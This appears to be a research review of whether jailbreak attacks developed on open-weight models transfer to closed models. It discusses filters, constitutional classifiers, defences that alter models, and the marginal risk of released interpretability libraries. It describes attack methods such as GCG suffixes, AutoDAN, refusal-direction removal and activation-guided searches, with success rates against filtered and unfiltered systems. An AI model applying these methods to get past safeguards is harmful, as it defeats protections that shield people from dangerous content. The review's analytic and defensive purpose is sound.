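Developers now offer more open models that could stand in for their closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the two gpt-oss models of August 2025 were OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says they are designed to follow the company's safety policies by default. They may therefore refuse many of the same requests as OpenAI's closed models, but they may not have learned the policies from the same examples or apply them in the same way internally. There appears to be no published test of whether attacks found on gpt-oss transfer unusually well to OpenAI's closed models.

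*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) partly tests whether attacks transfer more easily within Alibaba's Qwen family. It used open models as stand-ins for closed ones that process both images and text, including Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-Plus, and it treats open models from the same families as more plausible stand-ins than unrelated ones. But its main experiment trained the attack on all the open models together and then tested it on the closed ones, so a success on Qwen-VL-Max can't be credited to the open Qwen model. The stand-in for GPT-4o was MiniGPT-4, which OpenAI did not develop. The study chose it because it behaves similarly and had been used in earlier work, not because of any shared training.

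The best-documented pair of an open student and a closed teacher is Ministral 3 and Mistral Medium 3. Testing this pair would show whether an attack found on a student works unusually well on its teacher, but Mistral has deprecated Medium 3, so most outsiders can no longer run the test.

A company can also build a closed service on an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who do so inherit the model's flaws, including its vulnerability to adversarial attacks. An attacker who identifies the open model can develop attacks on the same weights, or on similar ones if the company has fine-tuned the model. Wu and colleagues' test of Gemma 3 1B against itself approximates this situation, and their prompts succeeded 79.9% of the time. The rate on a real service would also depend on its system prompt, its filters and any further training.

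## Which defences blunt transferred attacks?

A jailbreak on an open model only has to get past that model's refusal training. On a closed service, the provider may also filter prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can watch for accounts that send many suspicious requests, and it can update its filters after discovering a new attack. Researchers who test on open weights usually reproduce none of these defences, so their success rates overstate what an attacker could achieve against the service. The size of the gap depends on the filters and on how many harmless requests the provider is willing to refuse.

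### From a bare model to a deployed service

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten published jailbreak methods on 417 harmful requests, with one filter before the model and another after it. They argue that an attack should count as a success only if the prompt and the answer both pass the filters and a judge finds the answer harmful. Nearly every method was detectable by at least one of the filters they tried.

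Individual filters differed widely in how many attacks they caught, though. Without a filter, AutoDAN succeeded on 98% of requests to the open model Mistral 7B. With Llama Guard checking both stages, 13% of AutoDAN's attempts went undetected, compared with 37% for OpenAI's moderation classifier and 57% for InjecGuard, a filter designed to catch prompt injections. A provider can't know in advance which filter will catch a new attack, and running all of them would mean refusing more harmless requests.

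Nonsense strings are especially easy to filter. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared existing defences on three open models. One, a perplexity filter, blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna 13B from 71% to 9% but left AutoDAN's at 49%, because AutoDAN writes readable sentences. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful prompts, reduced both rates to 0% when it checked prompts before they reached Vicuna. Filters could therefore explain much of the failure of transferred GCG strings on recent closed models.

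Account monitoring is probably less effective against transferred attacks than against attacks that query the target, because the failed attempts happen offline, where the provider can't see them. But the attacker learns nothing about the provider's filters during the search. A prompt that works may stop working once the provider notices it, whereas an open model's developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

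### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published detailed tests of its own filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model used these rules to write example requests and answers, and the team trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. The output classifier updates its score with every new token and can stop an answer midway. To cover a new kind of harm, the team can change the rules and generate new training data without retraining the model that the classifiers protect.

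Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates. This makes sense because the classifier takes only the model's answer as input, so a prompt suffix that fools the model has no direct effect on the classifier.

Testing a model without its classifiers can greatly overstate how often attacks succeed against the full system. In one comparison, the team took a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system and sent them to several versions of it. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% for the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Testing the safety-trained model alone would have given a rate 28 times that of the system with both classifiers. The first two rates are probably low because many participants had changed what their questions asked to get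 past the classifiers, so the gap could be quite different for suffixes found on an open model.

The paper's best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype, which an estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real service.

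The second system was more practical. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. But the human participants had attacked only the prototype. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system can both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and rarely refuse harmless requests.

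### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing this. Its system judges each answer together with the request that produced it. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations, checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score combines the outputs of both classifiers.

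The team tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared it with their own version of the earlier design. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| | Earlier design | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 1 |
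| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

The successor clearly uses less compute than the earlier design, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the evidence is a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. No participant found a universal jailbreak during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the successor. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, so layered defences can still fail.

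Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Most of that drop did not come from the new design, because their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests. Some users can also face a higher refusal rate than the average. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

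These results provide little evidence about transferred attacks in general. The classifiers cover weapons that could cause mass casualties, while AdvBench and similar sets consist mostly of other requests, many of them about cybersecurity. A classifier trained only on weapons rules is unlikely to block a request for a phishing email with an adversarial suffix attached.

Neither paper's main results include a separate success rate for attacks developed on open models. The participants attacked the guarded system directly and could adapt to its replies, which someone sending a finished suffix can't do. Their limited success suggests that transferred suffixes would rarely work on the covered topics. Anthropic could test this by sending the same suffixes to Claude with and without the classifiers.

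### What extra layers add

Two filters work best together when they miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express this with a standard formula. If the filters let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that passes both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two filters each let through 20% of attacks, 4% of attacks pass both when the filters' failures are unrelated, and 12% pass both when the failures have a correlation of 0.5.

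Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, using attacks adapted to each safeguard. Their AutoDAN-style attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. Querying the model with several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt reduced the rate to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. When a language model wrote and revised the attacks instead, 19% got past the guard model, even though this second attack had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

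The seven safeguards together had a false-refusal rate of 83%, well above the 60% expected from their separate rates. Extra layers can therefore add many false refusals even when one layer provides most of the protection.

In this study, a probe on the model's activations blocked none of the attack prompts, although it distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well (AUROC 0.93). Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, and only about 1.4% succeeded. Their probe read every layer and monitored the answer as the model wrote it, while the other read a single layer. The attackers' access may also explain part of the difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed let the attack check every candidate prompt against the probe, which an outsider can't do with a closed model. If this access matters, the same probe would protect a closed model better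 than an open one.

### Training the target away from likely sources

Other defences try to stop attacks from transferring. *AnchorRep* describes a way to make the target's internal representations less like those of other models. The developer chooses a second model as an "anchor" and trains a small add-on to the target's weights. This training reduces the similarity between the two models' activations on harmful prompts, as measured by centred kernel alignment. It also moves the target's activations on harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and keeps its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. The method needs only 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreak examples.

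The team tested the method on five open models, using 2,000 prompts with GCG suffixes from 20 source models. The first two columns of figures give success rates for suffixes from other models, excluding the anchor. The last column gives the change in refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Protected model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
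| Mistral 7B | 34 | 1.0 | +4.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 6 | 0.0 | +6.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 3 | 0.4 | +6.2 |
| Phi-3 medium 14B | 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1.1 | −7.7 |

Only Mistral had much transfer to prevent. The other four models changed by at most six points, and part of that could come from a difference in scoring. An automatic judge produced the "before" figures, while people checked the "after" figures and removed false alarms. The team reports that checking both sets by hand changes the totals by only about one point. That difference is small for Mistral, but it is as large as Llama 3's starting rate.

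On Mistral, an earlier defence called Circuit Breakers reduced transfer as much as *AnchorRep* did, but it turned 22% of the model's answers to harmless requests into gibberish. On Llama 3, it did this to 77% of answers. *AnchorRep* produced no gibberish on any of the five models, which may be its clearest advantage.

It's less clear that moving the representations apart stops the attacks. When the team removed that part of the training on Mistral, transferred suffixes still succeeded 0% of the time, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 32.4 points instead of 4.1. The other training goals were evidently enough to block the suffixes, and the separation mainly kept the model from refusing more harmless requests. The team's measurements of undefended models also give mixed support to the idea that similarity causes transfer. Greater similarity went with more transfer within a model family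 (a correlation of 0.91) but less between families (−0.34).

The main transfer test used only GCG suffixes, although readable prompts have usually transferred better. When the team attacked Llama 3 directly with TAP's readable prompts, the protection lowered the success rate only from 50% to 42%. The largest protected model had 14 billion parameters, and none was closed. A closed model's provider could still use the method, since it requires only the provider's own model and an open one as the anchor.

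### Changing the source model

Du and colleagues also propose their own defence, which alters the open model an attacker might search on. They choose 100 "trap" strings that rarely occur in ordinary text and fine-tune the model so that suffixes containing them look promising to a search but seldom produce harmful answers. The search should then either get stuck or find a suffix that contains a trap. Anyone with the list of traps can recognise such a suffix.

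The paper overstates how well this protects the altered model itself. The abstract reports an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. This figure also excludes successful jailbreaks that contain a trap. Across five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each, 124 of 1,500 attempts produced harmful answers, and 109 of those contained a trap. The success rate including these is about 8%, still far below the 53% for undefended models. Most of the successes (91) came from an attack designed to transfer, which still worked on about 30% of requests.

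To test transfer, the team used that attack to build suffixes on each model before and after the fine-tuning, then sent the suffixes to four open models and three closed ones: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Source model | Open targets, before | Open targets, after | Closed targets, before | Closed targets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
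| Llama 3 8B | 20.75 | 8.00 | 15.00 | 10.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.00 | 14.50 | 10.33 | 10.33 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.00 | 7.75 | 2.00 | 3.67 |

Du and colleagues report that transfer fell by "12.75%" on open targets and "4.33%" on closed ones. These figures are percentage points and apply only to suffixes from Llama 3, for which the relative reductions were 61% and 29%. Averaged over all three sources, transfer fell by 5.5 points on open targets and only 0.9 on closed ones.

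Even the Llama 3 results depend heavily on one target. Success on Yi 1.5 9B fell from 47% to 11%, which accounts for 9 of the 12.75 points. With Qwen as the source, success on the same target rose from 25% to 51%. On the closed models, the success rate of the Llama 3 suffixes fell from 20% to 19% on Gemini, 14% to 8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 5% on GPT-4.1 mini. If each rate comes from 100 requests, as in the main test, the suffixes succeeded 13 fewer times in 300 attempts, which could be chance.

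The fine-tuning did not consistently reduce transfer when Qwen and Vicuna were the source models, but the team reports that the suffixes from these models contained recognisable traps. A closed model's provider could block those suffixes only if the open model's developer shared the list of traps. The traps were not recognisable in the suffixes from Llama 3.

The defence also works only if attackers search for suffixes on the altered model. They can use an older copy or another developer's model instead, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the altered model again, which might remove the traps. Suffixes found on the original models failed completely on their altered versions, so a provider might gain more by altering its own closed model than by relying on open-weight developers to alter theirs. But Du and colleagues tested this only between two versions of the same model, which are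 probably much more alike than an open model and a closed one.

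## What do released interpretability tools add to what open weights already allow?

Anyone who downloads an open model can compute its gradients, record its activations and edit its weights. Some developers and research groups also publish interpretability tools for these models. The largest releases are feature libraries, which are collections of pretrained sparse autoencoders, often with a short description of what each feature seems to represent. If these tools made closed models easier to jailbreak, developers would have a reason to withhold them, but how strong a reason depends on how much the tools help attackers who already have the weights.

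### Attacks ordered by the access they need

The table sorts published attacks by the access they require. Each rate is for a single prompt or suffix, although some teams allowed several attempts with it.

| Access required | Highest rate on a closed model | Rate on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target only | 100% on six Claude models, where the attacker wrote the start of the reply | 72%, with a hand-written prompt |
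| An open model's weights, for gradients or probabilities | 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GCG | 56%, with AutoDAN |
| The weights, plus activations on sample prompts | 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with AutoDAN and IRIS | 76%, with AutoDAN and IRIS |
| The weights, plus a trained sparse autoencoder | No published test found | No published test found |

The first row's figures come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, and the rest come from Huang and colleagues. Readers can't use the middle column to rank the kinds of access, because the targets differ and GPT-3.5 Turbo was an easy one. The 92% is also probably inflated.

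The comparison is fairer on GPT-4o, though the two teams used different judges. Prompts found by searching on an open model without reading its activations did worse than a prompt written by hand for GPT-4o. Adding the refusal direction to the search brought it up to about the same level as the handwritten prompt. Attacks that use activations do better with more tries. SCAV had a 92% success rate on GPT-4o when any of 50 suffixes could count, and Huang and colleagues report 100% by the same rule for IRIS on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with requests from *HarmBench*.

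OpenAI has since replaced both models. On GPT-5, the query-only method TAP succeeded in about 4.5% of prompt-injection trials, and transferred GCG strings succeeded in less than 1%. There appear to be no published tests of IRIS or SCAV on GPT-5 or later models, so the order in the table may no longer hold.

The last row is empty because Huang and colleagues tried their sparse-autoencoder version only on open Llama models. That version was weaker on its source model.

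### The refusal direction needs no feature library

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction without a sparse autoencoder. Besides the weights, they needed 320 prompts from public collections, 256 to compute candidate directions and 64 to choose the best one. The method requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers. They estimate that it can remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing.

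The other attacks in the third row have similar requirements. SCAV trains a linear classifier on activations from labelled prompts, and Wu and colleagues found their safety neurons in much the same way. If Google had published Gemma 3's weights without any autoencoders, an outsider could still have computed its refusal direction, trained the classifiers and run every search in the table. Google could have prevented this only by withholding the weights.

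A feature library is much larger than a refusal direction, which for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is a list of 4,096 numbers. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 networks trained on Llama 3.1 8B, in two sizes for each of four positions in all 32 layers. A network of the smaller size has 32,768 features. Each feature needs 4,096 numbers to detect it and another 4,096 to write it back, so the network has about 268 million parameters. The whole set has roughly 172 billion, more than 20 times as many as the model itself. Publishing such a library therefore saves other people a great deal of work, but the published attacks on closed models did not require that work.

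A library is large, but its many separate features give much finer detail than the refusal direction, which gives only one number for how strongly a model leans towards refusing. He et al. started from a feature that responds to historical events harmful to humanity and found a cluster of related features for wars, pandemics, natural disasters and financial crises. In principle, a search could target only the features behind one kind of refusal and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* showed something like this inside Gemma 2 9B, but by switching features off, which an attacker can't do in a closed model.

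A library of autoencoders can also be useful for models it wasn't trained on. He and colleagues trained theirs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and then used it on the chat version. Replacing the activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the chat model's prediction loss by only 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. They caution that the smaller increase may only mean that predictions on chat text are less sensitive to reconstruction errors. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that base-model autoencoders worked almost as well on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as autoencoders trained on that version. An attacker who knows that a closed service runs on a fine-tuned open model might therefore be able to use a library trained on the base model. However, neither team tested attacks, which are much harder than reconstructing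 activations from ordinary conversations.

### What developers have published

*Gemma Scope*, released in August 2024, covered Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* on December 19, 2025. It covers every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the company believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. To build it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained networks with more than a trillion parameters in total. Google has since released Gemma 4, so the tools cover an earlier generation of its open models.

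The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. Transcoders are trained to imitate a feed-forward block using a small number of active features, so researchers can trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. Linking many such steps gives an attribution graph, a map of the features that led the model to produce a particular token. The release includes versions tuned on chat conversations, which Google DeepMind recommends for studying jailbreaks and refusal. A permissive licence lets anyone copy and adapt the files.

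The tools are also easy to use. The website Neuronpedia lets people look up features without running a model themselves. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said the site would soon let visitors generate attribution graphs for Gemma 3. circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Anthropic released in 2025, produces such graphs for several open models. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one part of Gemma Scope 2, shows how to load an autoencoder with a few lines of code.

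The teams that released these tools wrote little about misuse. The main texts of the *Llama Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* papers don't discuss it, and neither do the accompanying announcement and download page. Google DeepMind presents its tools as defensive and hopes they will speed up work on "safety interventions against issues like jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy". But both Gemma Scope papers list finding new jailbreaks among the uses the teams would like to see. The teams mean testing by researchers who want to fix the weaknesses they find, but the same search would also help an attacker. Neither list addresses whether jailbreaks found on Gemma might work on Gemini.

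Arditi and colleagues accept that their attack "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open models, but they don't think it substantially changes the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Their argument concerns misuse of the open model itself, not attacks on closed ones. *Breaking Bad*, which used steering vectors to audit eight open models, warns that its methods could serve attackers as well as auditors.

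None of these works reports a real-world attack on a closed model that used a feature library, Neuronpedia or circuit-tracer. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a provider that catches a jailbreak sees only the text, which looks the same whether the attacker used a feature library, a plain gradient search or trial and error.

### Applying a marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what closed models and existing technology already allow. In six steps, an analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven earlier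 studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

The test was designed for models, but it also suits tools. Here the threat is that someone uses a feature library on an open model to find text that jailbreaks a closed one. The existing risk comes from all the attacks that need no library. The existing defences are the closed model's refusal training, filters and account monitoring, and these still apply because the attacker can send only text. The fourth step calls for a comparison of success rates:

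$$\Delta = s_{\text{with the tool}} - s_{\text{with what is already available}}$$

No team has tested a feature library on a closed model, so this section uses the refusal direction as its example. Huang and colleagues' results on GPT-4o provide three comparisons, and the hand-written prompt provides a fourth.

| What the attacker could do otherwise | Without the refusal direction (%) | With it (%) | Difference (points) |
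|---|---|---|---|
| Run AutoDAN and use each suffix only on its own request | 2 | 54 | +52 |
| Run AutoDAN and use the best suffix | 56 | 76 | +20 |
| Run AutoDAN and try all 50 suffixes | 70 | 86 | +16 |
| Write a prompt for GPT-4o by hand | 72 | 76 | +4 |

The same tool adds between 4 and 52 points, depending on what it is compared with. The first three rows show how much the refusal direction improves one search method. The last row comes closest to Kapoor and colleagues' question, because it compares the tool with the best single prompt an attacker could already have used. If each rate comes from 50 separate requests, a 4-point gain is a difference of two requests, with a 95% interval of about −13 to +21 points. On the Gemini models, the query-only method Puzzler beat the prompts developed with Gemma's neurons by about 25 points.

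A feature library has to improve on a stronger baseline than the refusal direction did, because the baseline now includes the refusal direction. On GPT-4o, the refusal direction had already produced most of the possible gain. IRIS reached 76% with one suffix and SCAV reached 92% with 50, so even a perfect attack could add only 24 points to the first result or 8 to the second.

Attacks on newer models have much more room to improve. The best attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reached a success rate of only 18.7% on GPT-5, so a better one could add up to about 80 points. An interpretability library might add nothing, but a low marginal risk on GPT-4o is little evidence of a low one on GPT-5 or its successors. The marginal risk therefore needs to be recalculated for each new target.

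Few developers make such calculations even for the models themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses comparing open-weight models with existing tools and closed models, but finds that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. The Gemma Scope 2 paper measures how faithfully its autoencoders reconstruct activations and how well a language model can explain their features. Its main results don't compare how often any attack succeeds with and without the autoencoders.

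### What the success rate leaves out

Attacks that succeed equally often can take different amounts of work. Winninger and colleagues' attack on Llama 3.2 1B, for example, took far less time than GCG. An attacker could use the time saved for more requests or more targets. A feature library also saves time, but mainly for people who want to study a model's features and would otherwise train the autoencoders themselves.

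The skill required can matter more than the success rate, as one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples illustrates. People could already make fake sexual images of others with Photoshop. Open image models still created a considerable marginal risk, because someone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no editing skills. In their other example, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. Both judgements date from February 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

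Neuronpedia makes it easier to find a feature linked to refusal, but turning that feature into text that works on another model still takes a search method and expertise. Once an expert has found a universal suffix, however, anyone can paste it into a chat window. To defend against this, a closed model's provider can run the same search first and train its filters on the results.

The success rate also doesn't measure how many failed attempts the provider could notice. Searching on an open model reduces that number, but this advantage comes from having the weights. A feature library would add to that advantage only if it reduced the number of candidates the attacker still had to try on the target.

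Small increases can add up across releases. Suppose a developer's test allows each new tool to raise attackers' success rate by up to 5 points over the previous tool. Five tools that each add 4 points would all pass, but together they would raise the rate by 20 points. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each tool with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before the first release.

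Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't compare a release's benefits with its risks or account for the downsides of not releasing, and that it can't cover threats nobody has thought of. It can therefore inform a decision about feature libraries but isn't enough to settle it.

### Do open tools mainly help defenders?

Google DeepMind cites studies of why models hallucinate, how to uncover hidden knowledge in a model, and how to train safer models as examples of safety research that used the first Gemma Scope. Researchers working on such questions need to know what the model represents and how it uses that information, whereas an attacker needs only a number to minimise. A library could therefore be useful for this research even if it is of little use for building jailbreaks.

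Outside testers benefit most, because they can't study a closed model's activations and often can't afford to train autoencoders. Kapoor and colleagues add that providers regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating earlier experiments. Open weights and tools stay available. *Breaking Bad*, an independent test, found that with one steering method Llama 3.3 70B gave jailbroken answers to up to 91% of harmful queries, while gpt-oss-120B resisted both methods tested. A company could use that result to choose between the two models.

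The best reply is that the weights alone may provide most of this benefit. *Breaking Bad* used steering methods that work directly on activations. The Gemma Scope 2 team says it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders), though it still hopes the release will be useful. McDougall and colleagues say it is an open problem whether autoencoders do better than simple baselines on practical tasks. If they don't, researchers lose little when a developer withholds a library.

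Providers of closed models don't depend on public autoencoder libraries. He et al. include in their survey of earlier work autoencoders for two closed models, Claude 3 Sonnet (up to 34 million features) and GPT-4 (up to 16 million). Those models' owners could use such tools for defence without publishing anything.

This reply weakens the case for both a large benefit and a large risk. If an autoencoder is no better than a simple direction for researchers finding or fixing jailbreaks, it is probably no better for attackers either. The evidence so far is consistent with a modest benefit to outside researchers, and nobody has measured the risk to closed models.

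### Should developers assess the tools before release?

Guided search has improved quickly. Adding the refusal direction, which is about the simplest internal measure available, made GCG much more successful on GPT-4o. Feature libraries now cover every layer of the Gemma 3 models, with versions made for chat and tools for tracing how a refusal forms. Someone may well find a way to use this detail in an attack that transfers. A developer can't recall a library that people have already copied, a point Kapoor and colleagues make about weights.

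*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers models rather than tools, argues that a comparison made at release can't settle how much harm will follow. In its example, DeepSeek-R1's better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, and later fine-tuning can weaken its safety training further. The paper recommends defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. For a feature library, these could include a new search method or a new closed model.

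Opponents can answer that an assessment before release would miss the attacks that cause concern, because nobody has invented them yet. Any library would pass on present evidence, since there is no result on a closed model to count against it. A developer that withheld its library also couldn't stop others from building one. Researchers at Fudan University and two other institutes in Shanghai, not at Meta, built *Llama Scope* using only the public weights and a public collection of text.

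These are good arguments against a long delay or a ban, but not against a test. Training the networks for Gemma Scope 2 was a very large project, and comparing a few searches with and without them would take little work by comparison. Google could also run the comparison against Gemini without breaking anyone's terms of service. Even finding no difference would be useful, because the tools' effect on these searches has so far been assumed rather than measured.

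### Is releasing the weights the decision that matters?

Every attack in the lower three rows of the access table starts from open weights. Publishing the weights also removes the developer's control over the model, because users can fine-tune away its safety training or delete its refusal direction, and the developer can't see what they do with the result. Publishing an autoencoder seems minor by comparison. On this view, a developer worried about internals-guided attacks should decide whether to accept that risk before it releases the weights.

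After releasing a model's weights, the developer still has to decide whether to release the interpretability library. Releasing the weights is the more important decision, but releasing the library could still add risk, and the size of that added risk has to be measured separately.

The marginal-risk test also counts against this view for closed models, because an attacker doesn't need any particular open model. Huang and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models from Llama 3, and Wu and colleagues' Gemma-based prompts worked almost as often on Grok as on Gemini. If Google had never released Gemma 3, attackers could have searched for attacks on a Llama, Qwen or Mistral model instead. Withholding one more model's weights would therefore do little to protect closed models, unless that model were an unusually good source of attacks on them. A close relative of the target might be one, but no published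 test has shown that sharing a developer with the target gives an open model this advantage.

For misuse of the open model itself, the decision about weights clearly matters more. A user who wants harmful help from an open model doesn't need an attack that transfers, and how much help they can get depends on the model's abilities. The framework therefore reserves its most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the leading closed ones. A feature library doesn't make its model more capable, and anyone with the weights can already remove the model's refusals for a few dollars.
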